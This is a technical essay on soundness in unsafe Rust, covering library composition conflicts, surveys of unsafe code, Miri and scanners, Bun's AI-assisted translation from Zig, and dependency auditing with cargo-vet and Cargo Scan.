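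Jung's list also includes Josephine, a library that lets JavaScript's garbage collector decide when to free Rust data. *Josephine* (2018) aims to ensure that programs built on its interface have no undefined behaviour. According to Jung, the library would be sound if Rust had neither unions nor `ManuallyDrop`, a wrapper that stops a value's destructor from running automatically. Jung considers it clearly settled that both belong in Rust, so Josephine counts as unsound, although its author could have proved it sound for a version of Rust without them.

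He is less sure about `Pin`, which Rust uses for values that must not move in memory. He calls it "seriously under-specified" and expects it to be involved in quite a few conflicts.

### Why the composition theorem survives

These cases do not contradict RustBelt's theorem, because it requires the proofs for both libraries to use the same meanings for types, and no choice of meanings makes both proofs succeed. A proof for `thread::scoped` must give the guard's type a requirement that its owner run the destructor before the borrowed data's lifetime ends. A proof for `Rc` has to cover every type of value that a program might put inside it. If some types carry such a requirement, the proof for `Rc` fails, because a reference cycle can keep the destructor from running. If no type does, the proof for `Rc` can succeed, but the proof for `thread::scoped` fails where the caller continues without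 waiting for the thread.

RustBelt's model, like `Rc`, allows a value to be leaked without its destructor running, so its proof for `Mutex` accounts for a thread that leaks its guard. Trying to prove `thread::scoped` sound in that model would have revealed the problem.

*Pre-RFC*, a draft safety standard for Rust, quotes the usual definition of soundness, which doesn't specify whether the safe code that uses a library may also call other libraries that contain unsafe code. If it may not, `thread::scoped` and `Rc` were both sound in 2015, and sound libraries can be unsound together. If it may, whether `thread::scoped` was sound depended on whether `Rc` was legitimate, which the definition doesn't settle.

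Rust lacks a common specification of what each type promises. Jung writes that resolving the conflicts requires stating the safety invariants of all Rust's types precisely, which would take something like RustBelt. Until then, Rust's developers have to decide case by case which library to call sound. An agent's tools can also be harmless individually but produce a forbidden result together. There too, someone first has to specify what each tool may assume about the others.

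### When unsafe code relies on safe code

A different failure needs only one crate with unsafe code. In a thread on the forum for Rust's developers, *Language vision regarding safety guarantees*, the participant ia0 describes a crate called foo, which forbids unsafe code, and a crate called bar, whose unsafe code relies on foo's answers. Suppose that foo has a function that finds the position of the largest byte in a list. In bar, a function fetches that byte:

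```rust
pub fn largest(data: &[u8]) -> Option<u8> {
    let i = foo::position_of_largest(data)?;
    Some(unsafe { *data.get_unchecked(i) })
}
```

The question mark makes the function return `None` if foo finds no position, as with an empty list. Suppose an update to foo mistakenly counts positions from 1 instead of 0. For the list 4, 9, 7, foo returns 2 and bar fetches 7, which is the wrong element, but the read is still memory-safe. For 4, 7, 9, foo returns 3 and bar reads past the end of the list, even though the unsafe code hasn't changed.

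In ia0's story, someone whose program uses bar runs the ordinary command for updating libraries. A few days later, their bitcoins have been stolen through the undefined behaviour, although no crate in the program has anything to do with bitcoins.

RustBelt's method would reject bar. The type of foo's function guarantees only a whole number or `None`, so a proof of `largest` can assume nothing more. That proof would fail, just as the proof for `byte_at` fails with the wrong comparison sign. Testing the position before using it would repair bar. Otherwise the proof has to include what foo computes, and it holds only for versions of foo that compute it correctly.

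The thread's contract argument rests on a distinction between a function's logic contract, which covers what it should compute, and its safety contract, which covers what unsafe code may rely on to avoid undefined behaviour. Rust separates the two for callers, so a caller's logic errors must not corrupt memory inside a sound library. But ia0 argues that Rust has no such barrier between a library and its dependencies. By convention, unsafe code may rely on whatever its dependencies promise in their logic contracts, so any logic error in foo can become a memory error in bar. foo's author can't stop unsafe code from relying on foo this way, even with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`.

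This also makes reviews more work. A reviewer who wants to know whether bar is safe has to check whether foo is correct, and check again for each new version.

### The Rustonomicon's answer

The Rustonomicon says that unsafe code can't trust safe code without care, but it also raises an obvious difficulty with this rule. The unsafe code in `BTreeMap`, the sorted map, can't trust the ordering that users supply through an interface called `Ord`, yet it relies on integers and slices (views of part of a list), which are also safe to use.

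The handbook explains that the risks differ in scope. Rust has one implementation of integers and one of slices, both maintained by the people who maintain the map, and if either were broken, every Rust program would be at risk. But anyone can implement `Ord`, so trusting it would mean trusting every present and future implementation, and at least one is bound to be wrong.

By this reasoning, foo is somewhere in between, because bar's author chose one particular crate and could read its code but doesn't control the next version. A participant in the thread finds the handbook's answer superficial and wants a formal rule instead of a judgement about the degree of risk.

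Preparing for any ordering is also difficult. In *Language vision regarding safety guarantees*, a participant cites a bug report in which `BTreeMap`, the handbook's example of defensive code, frees the same memory twice. The map's code relied on every comparison finishing, but a comparison in Rust can panic, stopping with an error while the program unwinds out of it. If the program catches the panic and then uses the damaged map, it causes undefined behaviour. A proof in RustBelt's model could also have missed the error, because λRust leaves out the clean-up after a panic.

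### Should crates declare what others may rely on?

Under the proposal in the thread, each crate would document its safety guarantees and would have none by default. Bar's author would then look for a guarantee that foo's positions are valid. If there was none, the author could ask for one, choose another crate or check the position. Foo would be at fault for any unsoundness if it broke a declared guarantee, and otherwise bar would be. The standard library could declare in one sentence that unsafe code may rely on all of its documented behaviour.

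An older version of the idea would add a keyword, `robust`. A participant in *Safe code relied upon by unsafe is effectively unsafe* explains that only the part of a function's documentation headed "Robustness" would count in an argument for soundness. Rust has not adopted the keyword, but it has a narrower mechanism in which a programmer writes `unsafe` to vouch for an implementation of an interface. The standard library uses this for sequences that report their own length, so that other unsafe code can rely on that length.

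Several participants rejected the premise. One held that safe code can never be to blame for undefined behaviour, so bar's author must review foo and should either require the exact version reviewed or copy the code into bar. That would work, but bar would stop receiving corrections to foo automatically. ia0 also replied that it turns the two crates into one, which avoids the question of what may pass between them. Microsoft sets a narrower boundary, allowing safe functions to rely on behaviour guaranteed elsewhere in the same module.

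A participant in *Language vision regarding safety guarantees* also objects that a function has only one contract. Someone who publishes a sorting function promises sorted output, and users decide whether they trust that promise enough to rely on it for memory safety. The participant compares this to using Fermat's Last Theorem in a safety argument, which doesn't require permission from Andrew Wiles, who proved it. The objection is right that the user bears the risk. But without a declaration, bar's author has to guess which of foo's documented properties foo's author considers critical.

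The participants also argued about a real case, the vulnerability CVE-2024-27308. The crate mio notifies programs when a network connection has something to deliver, and identifies each connection by a number called a token. Its documentation guarantees that mio will not return a connection's token after a program deregisters that connection, but on Windows it sometimes did. Older versions of tokio looked the token up in a table, so an outdated token was an ordinary bug. From version 1.30.0, tokio converted the token directly into a memory address, which made the same bug a vulnerability.

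Some people thought the advisory should name tokio, since its unsafe code caused the undefined behaviour. The advisory named mio instead, because mio had broken a documented guarantee and the developers made the repair there. The same team maintains both crates, so there was little to dispute, but it would have been harder to assign blame if the maintainers had been strangers. One participant in *Language vision regarding safety guarantees* considers blame a social question that no technical rule can fully settle. By the end of the discussion, ia0 conceded that the present convention spares authors from negotiating every guarantee beforehand, since they only have to sort out what they meant in the rarer cases where something goes wrong.

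On Linux, mio gets the same guarantee from the operating system, so tokio's memory safety depends on the kernel behaving as documented. A participant who had seen a Linux system call depart from its documentation recommended keeping a list of valid references and passing around positions in that list. If the kernel then returned a wrong value, the program would misbehave without corrupting its memory. Tokio did something close to this before version 1.30.0, and the extra check usually takes little time compared with the network operation.

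## How far unsafe code spreads and how often safe wrappers fail

One unsound wrapper voids Rust's safety guarantee for the whole program. The practical risk depends on how many programs contain unsafe code and how often programmers wrap it incorrectly. A tool can count unsafe code across a whole registry, but showing that a particular wrapper is unsound takes a test, an analysis or a careful reader. Researchers therefore know much more about how common unsafe code is than about how often its wrappers fail.

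### Counting unsafe code on crates.io

Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020), in *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, surveyed crates.io as of September 2018. Of the 18,478 registered crates, 15,097 were still available and compiled on the researchers' Ubuntu system. About 29% used the keyword `unsafe`, and more than 90% of all crates had fewer than ten unsafe blocks. The keyword was more common in popular crates. Of the roughly 500 crates that account for 90% of downloads, 473 compiled, and 52.5% of those used it. The researchers suggest that popular crates more often use unsafe code for speed or to connect to C libraries.

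On average, a crate depended on twelve others. Counting those as well changes the picture:

| | Some dependency has unsafe code | No dependency has unsafe code |
|---|---|---|
| Crate has unsafe code of its own | 23% | 12% |
| Crate has none of its own | 38% | 27% |

Only 27% of crates had no unsafe code in themselves or any of their dependencies. Another 38%, like axum, contain no unsafe code themselves but have dependencies that do, so reading only the crate would not reveal the unsafe code it brings into a program. The top row adds up to 35%, whereas the keyword search gave 29%, so these percentages are approximate.

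A program that depends on a crate with unsafe code may never run that code, because it might use only one safe function from the crate. Evans and colleagues therefore also built call graphs, which record the functions that each function may call. Their procedure first marks every function that contains an unsafe block, then repeatedly marks the callers of marked functions until it finds no more. It would mark `byte_at`, then its callers, then their callers, and so on to the top of the program.

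Some calls have no fixed target. Suppose a function calls a method `baz` on whatever object it receives, and two libraries provide objects with that method, but only one library's version uses unsafe code. Which version will run can't be determined from the graph, so the researchers did the analysis twice. They found that 44.8% of crates contained only safe functions if every unknown target was assumed to be unsafe, and 53.8% if every unknown target was assumed to be safe. Both figures are well above 27%, largely because many crates depend on unsafe code that they never call. The share of crates with some unchecked code is therefore 55% under the first assumption and 46% under the second, so the abstract's claim that the compiler cannot fully check more than half of Rust libraries holds only under the first.

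The call graphs also stop at the standard library. Evans and colleagues treated its safe functions as safe even when they use unsafe code internally, as in `Vec`. Otherwise, hardly any crate would have passed. This choice makes sense in a study of what crate authors do, but it leaves out code that nearly every Rust program has to trust.

Most unsafe blocks call functions that someone else has marked `unsafe`. These calls made up 79% of the unsafe operations in those blocks, and following raw pointers made up 16%. About 65% of the calls went to Rust functions and only 22.5% to C, so rewriting C libraries in Rust would leave most of the unsafe code in place. Nearly half of the calls to Rust functions went to the core of the standard library, where `get_unchecked` is defined. Typical unsafe code therefore works like `byte_at`, calling a function that has a documented condition and making sure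 the condition holds.

These figures are old. When the researchers rechecked the most downloaded crates in June 2019, 82% had the same number of unsafe blocks as ten months earlier, 10% had more and 8% had fewer. That suggests habits were stable over that period, but it is weak evidence about the registry in 2026.

### Why a low rate still reaches most programs

Go, a memory-safe language, has a similar way around its checks, a package named `unsafe`. In *Uncovering the Hidden Dangers*, Lauinger, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2020) took the 500 most-starred Go projects on GitHub and dropped 150 that didn't support Go's current dependency management system and 7 that didn't compile, leaving 343. Together with their dependencies, these projects contained more than 62,000 packages. Only 5.46% of the imported packages used unsafe code, but 90.96% of the projects had at least one such package in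 their dependency tree. Of the projects, 38% used `unsafe` in their own code.

A simple calculation shows how a low rate per package can reach so many projects. If each package has probability *p* of containing unsafe code, independently of the others, then a project with *n* packages contains some with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.0546, a project with 10 packages has a 43% chance of containing unsafe code, and a project with 50 packages has a 94% chance.

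Real packages aren't independent, so the formula shows only the general trend. For the Rust survey, with a rate of 29% and thirteen crates (the crate itself and its twelve dependencies), it predicts that 99% of crates have unsafe code somewhere, but Evans and colleagues found 73%. Twelve is an average, and the number of dependencies varies widely. A crate with none can't inherit unsafe code. Programs also share many popular libraries. If one of those is unsound, the error reaches many programs at once, though a single repair reaches them too.

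The surveys count unsafe code whether or not it is sound, so none of these numbers is an error rate. A survey would count `byte_at` whether its comparison is `<`, which is sound, or `<=`, which isn't. The Go figures also include operations that can hardly do harm. For example, Lauinger and colleagues' tool counts `Sizeof`, which only reports how much memory a type takes up.

The researchers did find real errors. Many Go projects save time by converting a string into a list of bytes without copying it. They build the list's internal record by hand and fill in the address and length of the string's memory. Go's garbage collector frees memory once nothing refers to it, but it doesn't count the address in a handmade record as a reference. If the collector runs at the wrong moment, it frees the string, leaving the list pointing to freed memory. Callers can't see this danger from the function's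 input and output types, which are the same as those of any other string-to-bytes conversion. An unsound wrapper in Rust fails in the same way. By the time they published, the researchers had sent projects 14 sets of corrections covering more than 60 potentially dangerous uses.

The Rust web framework Actix had more than 100 unsound uses of unsafe code. According to Evans and colleagues, the Rust community discovered them only after a worried user posted about them online, and some soundness concerns remained a year later. Evans and colleagues also asked twenty Rust programmers how they make sure their unsafe code is correct. The most common answer, given by 65%, was that they read it very carefully until they are convinced. Half said they write more tests.

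### Looking for wrappers that fail

Miri, a tool from the Rust project, makes such tests more useful. It runs a Rust program and stops with an error when it detects undefined behaviour, even if the program would seem to work without Miri. But it can only check what the program does during that run. Suppose the faulty version of `byte_at`, which uses `<=`, is given a list of five bytes. A test that asks for positions 3 and 9 passes under Miri, because position 3 is valid and the function rejects position 9 without reading. Only a test that asks for position 5 exposes the error.

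Miri's documentation likewise says that code is definitely unsound if Miri finds undefined behaviour, but that if it finds none, the programmer may need to try more inputs. The documentation also requires sound code to stay free of undefined behaviour "even in combination with other sound code". That condition covers conflicts like the one between `Rc` and scoped threads, which a library's own tests are unlikely to reveal.

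Miri, an interpreter for Rust, generally cannot follow a program into C. McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich studied Rust libraries that call functions written in other languages. They ran Miri together with an interpreter for the compiled C code, so they could observe both sides of a call, and found dozens of cases of undefined or undesired behaviour. This approach depends on the tests that a library already has. The total also includes behaviour that was undesired but not undefined, so it isn't a count of cases in which Rust's safety guarantee failed.

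Other tools read the code without running it. Rudra, a scanner from 2021, searched the crates on crates.io for a few known error patterns. In one pattern, unsafe code temporarily leaves data in an invalid state and calls a user-supplied function. If that function panics, Rust may run a destructor on the invalid data during cleanup. The double free in `BTreeMap` also came from code that hadn't allowed for a panic. A scanner can cover a whole registry and find errors that no test has triggered. However, it misses errors that don't fit its patterns, and a person has to separate the real errors from the false alarms.

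Language models have now extended this kind of search to the standard library itself. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, describes what a Microsoft research group found with Hyenas, an AI-powered scanner. It turned up several memory-safety errors in `std` and `core`, the two main parts of the library, and in some cases a program written entirely in safe Rust could cause undefined behaviour. Bae sorts the errors by what the unsafe code wrongly trusted:

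- other code not to panic;
- users' implementations of an interface to be correct;
- the underlying system to behave as expected.

Similar assumptions appear in cases outside this scan. A map that relies on a user's ordering wrongly trusts the user's implementation, and tokio assumes that Linux behaves as documented. Bae considers errors involving panics and users' implementations still difficult to avoid, even though Rust programmers know about them, and concludes that Rust's standard is hard to meet but worth keeping.

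So the surveys' assumption that the standard library is safe was convenient but inaccurate. The Rustonomicon justifies trusting the library's integers and slices on the grounds that a few people maintain one implementation for everybody. That arrangement makes errors easier to repair, but it didn't prevent them, even in code that experienced Rust developers had been reading for years.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate for safe wrappers from these discoveries, because that would require a random sample of wrappers and a reliable verdict on each, ideally a proof. Scanners detect only the kinds of errors they are designed to detect, tests reveal only the errors they trigger, and vulnerability lists contain only errors that someone noticed and reported. The number of known errors may therefore rise because the code got worse or because the search improved.

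### Bun's translation from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for building and testing them. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers mostly manage memory by hand. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) gives memory leaks and a series of crashes from reading freed memory as the reason for rewriting it in Rust. In safe Rust, the compiler would have rejected many of these mistakes.

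Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that translating them by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, gave him a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. He used it to translate the program in eleven days in May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000 at the public price. Up to 64 copies worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

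Sumner chose a nearly line-by-line translation so that Bun would keep its structure and its developers could still navigate the code. That choice explains much of the unsafe code. Where the Zig version passed raw addresses between functions, the Rust version often did too, and using those addresses required the keyword `unsafe`. Bun also relies on large C and C++ libraries, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser.

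One error that the reviewers caught at such a boundary involved a pipe, a channel for passing data between programs. The Rust code owned the pipe and called the C library libuv to close it. The call returned immediately, but libuv closes the pipe a little later and uses its memory until then. Rust frees that memory when the owning variable goes out of scope, so libuv would have used freed memory, and its clean-up function would have freed it a second time. The code compiled because the compiler can't check what libuv does after the call returns. The fix deliberately leaked the pipe so that only libuv's clean-up function would free it.

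Before the merge, the developers also looked for violations of the aliasing rule, which gives a mutable reference exclusive access to its value. If a function holds such a reference and calls out to JavaScript, the compiler may assume that the value hasn't changed when the call returns and reuse an old copy. But the JavaScript code can call back into Bun and change the value through another pointer. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an analysis of the project's repository written with the help of AI agents, reports that the search began with 277 suspicious places. Inspection of the machine code confirmed that the compiler had produced wrong instructions in 23 of them. Another 46 places broke the rule without any visible effect in that build. The developers changed their code generator to avoid much of the problem and repaired 22 of the 23 confirmed cases individually, but missed one.

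Bun's tests contain more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could use them to compare the two versions. All of them passed on every platform before he merged the new code on 14 May. No other person approved the change, as michaellady notes, though Sumner writes that he read a lot of the code and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies.

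### A safe function that returned freed memory

Within two days of the merge, someone reported that safe code could cause undefined behaviour in the new version. The error was in `PathString`, a type that stores the address and length of a piece of text such as a file name. In outline, the demonstration went like this:

```rust
let text: Box<[u8]> = Box::from(*b"notes.txt");
let path = PathString::init(&text);
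drop(text);
let bytes = path.slice();
```

The first line allocates memory for nine bytes. `init` receives a reference to them and records their address and length. `drop` frees the memory, and `slice` then uses the recorded values to build a new reference, which points to freed memory. These four lines contain no `unsafe` keyword.

Normally, the compiler would have rejected this at the third line. A type that holds a borrowed reference includes the reference's lifetime, and the compiler won't let a program free the memory while a value of that type is still in use. But `init` kept only the address and discarded the lifetime, as Abhay's KB's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) explains. The compiler could no longer tell that `path` was connected to `text`. The unsafe block inside `slice` then treated the address as valid, though nothing ensured that it was. Miri reported a dangling reference, meaning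 one that points to memory the program may no longer use, in the error message quoted in ndiddy's *Rust codebase fails Miri checks with dangling reference UB in unsafe slice*.

Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* calls the problem small in code but structurally serious, because any caller of `slice` could trigger it. The claim is right about soundness, but the demonstration doesn't show that Bun itself ever frees the text too early. If every existing call in Bun keeps the text alive long enough, the program runs correctly, though a call added later could still free it too early.

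The proposed repair was to mark `init` as `unsafe`. The function would still discard the lifetime, but each caller would have to write an unsafe block and take responsibility for keeping the text alive, which a programmer can check where the call is made. A stronger repair would keep the lifetime in the type, so the compiler could check each use, or give each `PathString` its own copy of the text, which takes time and memory.

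### What Bun's audit counted

A week after the merge, the project published an audit of all the unsafe code in the new version, on a page labeled as AI-generated (Bun, 2026). The audit counts 13,365 unsafe blocks, of which an estimated 9,300 could become safe code and 4,000 would have to stay unsafe. Two-thirds of the blocks were there for speed, because of the translation from Zig, or to interface with other languages.

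The audit counts an unsafe block as removed only if safe code cannot cause undefined behaviour in the version that users run. A check that exists only in test builds doesn't qualify, nor does a wrapper that only hides the safety condition. For several of the largest groups, two classifiers judged each block separately, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements by looking at the code. The figures for the smaller groups are estimates, so 9,300 is a planning figure rather than a measured count.

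The first of the plan's eight steps is to correct the safe functions that are already wrong. Bun notes that this doesn't reduce the number of unsafe blocks. It could even increase the number while making the program sounder, because if `init` becomes unsafe, every function that calls it needs an unsafe block. A programmer could also lower the count but make the program worse by hiding many unsafe operations inside one wrapper that accepts any address.

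By early July, the count had hardly changed. Sumner reports about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, with roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines inside unsafe blocks. About 78% of the blocks are a single line that handles a pointer from C++ or makes one call into a C library. He had planned from the start to do most of the clean-up after version 1.4 was released. He expects the total to fall, but never to the level of a project written purely in Rust.

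The developers had meanwhile been repairing errors. One change soon after the merge covered 36 security problems that could be reached in practice, but the developers dropped three of the automatic fixes because they were faulty. One of the three would have introduced a read of freed memory, according to michaellady. In the week of the merge, the developers also began to run Miri on selected crates, and the same work repaired a serious aliasing error in `HiveArray`, one of Bun's collection types, according to *2026 W20* (2026), a digest of Bun's changes.

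By July, Miri covered a growing part of the code, and the project had been through eleven rounds of AI security review. An automatic tester had also run Bun's parsers, the parts that read source code and data files, 100 billion times on generated input, which led to around 15 proposed fixes. Generated input works well for testing parsers, but many of Bun's unsafe blocks are at the boundary with C and C++, where Miri is least useful.

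The move to Rust also prevented some damage. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the translation accidentally left in a placeholder that made the list far too small for some real projects. Filling the list exposed an off-by-one index error carried over from the Zig version. Bun's Zig releases for macOS and Linux didn't check such accesses, so the same error could have written past the end of the list's memory. The Rust version stopped with an error instead. The crash was one of 19 known regressions from the translation, all of which the developers have since fixed. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes.

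Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has used the translated code since version 2.1.181, released on 17 June, two months before *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable release on 20 August. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change apart from a 10% faster start on Linux. Any check that Claude Code makes in its own program before it calls a tool now runs on Bun, so the trusted core of that check includes Bun's unsafe blocks and the C and C++ libraries beneath them.

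## How much code an audit has to cover

*Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* (Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues, 2026) reports that hyper, the web library beneath axum, and its dependencies total 30 packages and about 160,000 lines of code. Few teams can read all of that. Reviewers could leave most of it unread if they could reliably find the small part that can do damage and check it well enough to be sure of each piece they approve.

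### Sharing audits with cargo-vet

Projects that use the same dependencies can save work by sharing audits. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet*, the handbook for a tool of that name, compares the dependencies of Firefox, the Rust compiler and wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. Firefox used 406 crates from crates.io, the Rust compiler used 357 and wasmtime used 310. All three projects used 107 of the same crates, so one audit of any of those could serve three teams.

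A project that uses cargo-vet keeps a file of audits. Each entry names a crate, a version, a criterion that the crate meets and usually the auditor. The tool checks that every outside crate the project uses has an entry. If a developer adds a crate or version without one, the check fails and the project's automatic tests reject the change. The developer can then audit the crate or import another organisation's entries. Google began sharing its entries because its own projects were duplicating work, according to *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023). A project that imports Mozilla's entries doesn't automatically accept the ones that Mozilla imports from others, so each team decides directly whom to trust.

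An auditor can check an update by reviewing the changes rather than the whole new version. If version 1.2.3 meets the criterion and the changes leading to 1.2.4 preserve it, then 1.2.4 meets it too. But the auditor also needs to understand the code that the changes affect. In `byte_at`, for example, the change from `<` to `<=` looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the unsafe block below it. Mozilla therefore makes auditors responsible for understanding the old version well enough to know that the changes preserve its properties.

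A successful check can mean very little, though. When a team first installs cargo-vet, the tool exempts all the project's existing dependencies, so the check succeeds before anyone has read any of their code. A team can also approve in advance whatever a particular crates.io account publishes. For example, Mozilla's published audit file for Firefox approves every release of one audio crate that a certain developer published from May 2019 to February 2026, with a note that he wrote most of the crate. Even when someone submits an ordinary audit, there is "no real way to check their work," according to the handbook.

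Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines what an auditor certifies. The stricter of the two standard criteria, safe-to-deploy, requires the auditor to fully understand a crate's unsafe blocks and its use of "powerful imports", such as access to files, but not to review all of the crate's logic.

### Harm from safe code

Powerful imports matter because Rust's safety guarantee doesn't stop safe code from deleting files, starting other programs or sending data over the internet. A reviewer who reads only unsafe blocks would miss a crate that steals passwords in safe code.

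On Linux, safe code can even corrupt memory by way of a file. The system presents each running program's memory as a special file, `/proc/self/mem`, which debugging tools use. Hassnain and Stanford (2024), in *Counterexamples in Safe Rust*, showed how a program can write to this file. The following function is a slight variant of theirs:

```rust
fn overwrite(address: u64, value: u8) -> std::io::Result<()> {
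    let mut memory = OpenOptions::new()
        .write(true)
        .open("/proc/self/mem")?;
    memory.seek(SeekFrom::Start(address))?;
    memory.write_all(&[value])
}
```

The function opens the file, moves to the position corresponding to a memory address and writes one byte there. Safe code can obtain such an address because Rust restricts following a raw pointer but not creating one or converting it to a number. The compiler treats this as ordinary file access. Hassnain and Stanford's second example writes past the end of a `Vec` and then changes the `Vec`'s recorded size so that safe code can read the new element.

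The Rust project considers this outside its safety guarantee. *Module io*, a page of the standard library's documentation, classes `/proc/self/mem` as external to the program, along with debuggers and people with physical access to the machine, even if the program itself controls it. Preventing such access requires a sandbox that restricts the whole program. The project's position is consistent, since otherwise every function that opens a file would have to be `unsafe`. But the memory is still corrupted, so an auditor concerned with memory corruption has to check file access too.

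Hassnain and Stanford also searched the 500 most downloaded crates and 500 random ones for public functions through which a caller's input could trigger such an attack. They found 29 cases that involved running commands, 11 that involved changing environment variables (settings that programs pass to one another) and 7 that involved files. For instance, a function in the crate autocfg finds the compiler's version by running whatever command the caller supplies. These functions are dangerous only when an attacker can choose the argument.

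### How Cargo Scan selects code for review

Zoghbi and colleagues built Cargo Scan to find these operations as well as the unsafe ones. It treats both as effects, meaning things that a function does beyond returning a value. By default, it doesn't count changes to data through Rust's ordinary references, since the compiler already controls those. Its list of effects has three parts:

- unsafe operations, such as following a raw pointer or calling a C function;
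- calls to the parts of the standard library that deal with files, networks, other programs and similar matters;
- the creation of a closure or function pointer that may have one of the other effects when some code calls it later.

The last group saves reviewers a good deal of work. The tool flags the place that creates a closure, and only if the closure's body contains something dangerous. Rust programs constantly pass closures to general functions such as `map`, which applies a closure to each element of a sequence. If the tool flagged every place where a closure might run, it would flag every use of `map`.

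Cargo Scan reads a package's source code and compares each call with its list. When two functions share a name, it uses type information from rust-analyzer, a program many editors use to analyze Rust code. It also builds a call graph. In hyper, the function `bind` appears only to assemble a server object, but it calls a function that opens a network connection for listening. The graph connects the two, so the reviewer doesn't have to find the link by reading. When a call could go to several implementations of a method, the tool combines the effects of all those in the package.

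The reviewer then goes through the effects in a code editor and marks each one *safe* or *unsafe* if the surrounding code is enough to decide. In `byte_at`, for example, the test above the read is enough. If the answer depends on how other code calls the function, the reviewer marks the effect *caller-checked*.

### When safety depends on the caller

Zoghbi and colleagues illustrate the third mark with a function like this one:

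```rust
fn read_file(path: &Path) -> String {
    std::fs::read_to_string(path).unwrap()
}
```

A function might return a file's contents, or stop the program if it can't read the file. One caller may use it to load a settings file and another to read the user's private keys. A reviewer can't tell these uses apart by reading the function alone, and so would have to guess whether to label it safe or unsafe.

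Once the reviewer marks the effect as caller-checked, Cargo Scan adds every call to `read_file` to the list for review. If `load_settings` always passes the path `settings.toml`, the reviewer can mark that call safe and doesn't need to review the callers of `load_settings`. If a public function `show` passes on whatever path it receives, its call is caller-checked too, and reviewers of the crates that use `show` must check how they call it. Cargo Scan records this in a file, so those reviewers can see which functions need attention without reading the library again. A cargo-vet entry can record this information only in free-text notes.

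An agent's file-reading tool is much the same function, called by a language model. A reviewer can't read the model to find out which paths it will pass, so either the tool or the checking layer has to test the path instead of leaving that duty to the model.

A vulnerability in rust-embed shows how such a duty can go unmet between crates. The crate packs the files from a chosen folder into the finished program. In debug builds, which developers use for testing, it normally reads them from disk instead. RustSec's *RustEmbed generated get method allows for directory traversal* (2021) explains that the debug version didn't check whether a requested file was inside the folder. If a program was supposed to serve files from `src/`, a request for `../../../etc/passwd` could return the system's list of user accounts. Each `..` means the folder above, so the request needed the right number of them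 to reach that file.

One crate defined the interface, a second implemented it, and a third, a helper, read the file. The helper could reasonably leave the check to its callers, but no caller made it. Searching the faulty code for `unsafe` or for file system calls would have found nothing, because the read happened in the helper. A caller-checked mark in the helper would have sent a reviewer to the place where the check was missing, though the reviewer would still have had to notice its absence. From version 6.3.0, rust-embed works out the file's real location and refuses anything outside the folder.

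### What the hyper audit measured

Zoghbi and colleagues audited hyper twice, and the published figures come from different rounds. In the first round, they reviewed every effect in the seven packages of hyper's standard configuration. On average, 30.8% of a package's effects were caller-checked. They had to look at 3.1 places per effect, counting the place where it occurs, so most chains of responsibility were short. On average, only 5.2% of public functions passed a duty on to other crates, but an audit that approves or rejects whole crates would record none of these duties.

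The second round enabled all of hyper's optional features, which brought the total to 30 packages. It also used default audits, which Cargo Scan generates without a human reviewer. A default audit marks every effect in a dependency as caller-checked and passes it up through all its callers to the crate's public functions. This assumes the worst about each function, so it may flag harmless ones. Cargo Scan can then drop everything hyper can't reach. For example, hyper calls only a fraction of Tokio, a large library. Of the 30 packages, 17 still had something to review.

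For the seven packages in both rounds, the lines in functions that needed review were as follows:

| Package | With default audits | Full audit |
|---|---|---|
| hyper | 1,453 | 1,816 |
| bytes | 1,425 | 1,858 |
| http | 258 | 583 |
| The other four together | 9 | 35 |
| Total | 3,145 | 4,292 |

The automatic method reduced the amount of code to read by about a quarter, even with worst-case assumptions, because it leaves out functions that hyper doesn't use. Another program that calls other functions in bytes would therefore need its own review, whereas a full audit of bytes would serve both programs.

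The paper's abstract gives the median share of each package's lines that reviewers had to read as 0.2%, but the body gives 0.4%, along with a mean of 13.1%. The mean is much higher because a few packages contain most of the effects. If the median covers all 30 packages, it falls just above the 13 that count as zero, so it mainly reflects how many packages needed no review. Applying 0.4% to all 160,000 lines would give 640 lines, but reviewers had to read 2,878 in hyper and bytes alone.

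*Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* (Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues, 2025), the abstract of a talk a year earlier, put the median at 13.2%. This figure is so close to the later mean that it may also be a mean. A team planning an audit should expect to review thousands of lines, though that is far less than the whole. The researchers report that, in more than a year of commercial use, Cargo Scan cut the review of new crates from several days to a few hours, but they present this as an anecdote, not a measurement.

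### What an effect-free crate can still do

Cargo Scan found no effects in 3,434 of the 10,000 most downloaded crates, and about 85% of the effects it found were in roughly 3% of the crates. Zoghbi and colleagues conclude that the effect-free crates are safe to use without human review, but they judged each crate without its dependencies. A crate with no effects of its own may call one that opens files, just as a crate without unsafe code often depends on one that contains it.

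An effect-free crate can also cause harm by returning a wrong value. The crate foo from the forum discussion only computes a number, but a wrong number can make bar read past the end of a list. A crate that tidies up file paths may never open a file itself, but if it returns a path outside the permitted folder, another crate will open the file at that path. A strict reviewer would catch both problems where the values are used, because bar's `get_unchecked` call and the other crate's file access are listed for review. Auditors can skip the effect-free crates only if the reviewers of the remaining crates never rely on a value from one of them without checking it.

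A similar gap exists within a single crate. A safe method like `evil` has no effect by Cargo Scan's definition, so the tool leaves it off the list, and the unsafety isolation graph omits it too. The auditor still has to look for such methods, but the count of lines to review covers only functions that contain an effect, so it excludes this work.

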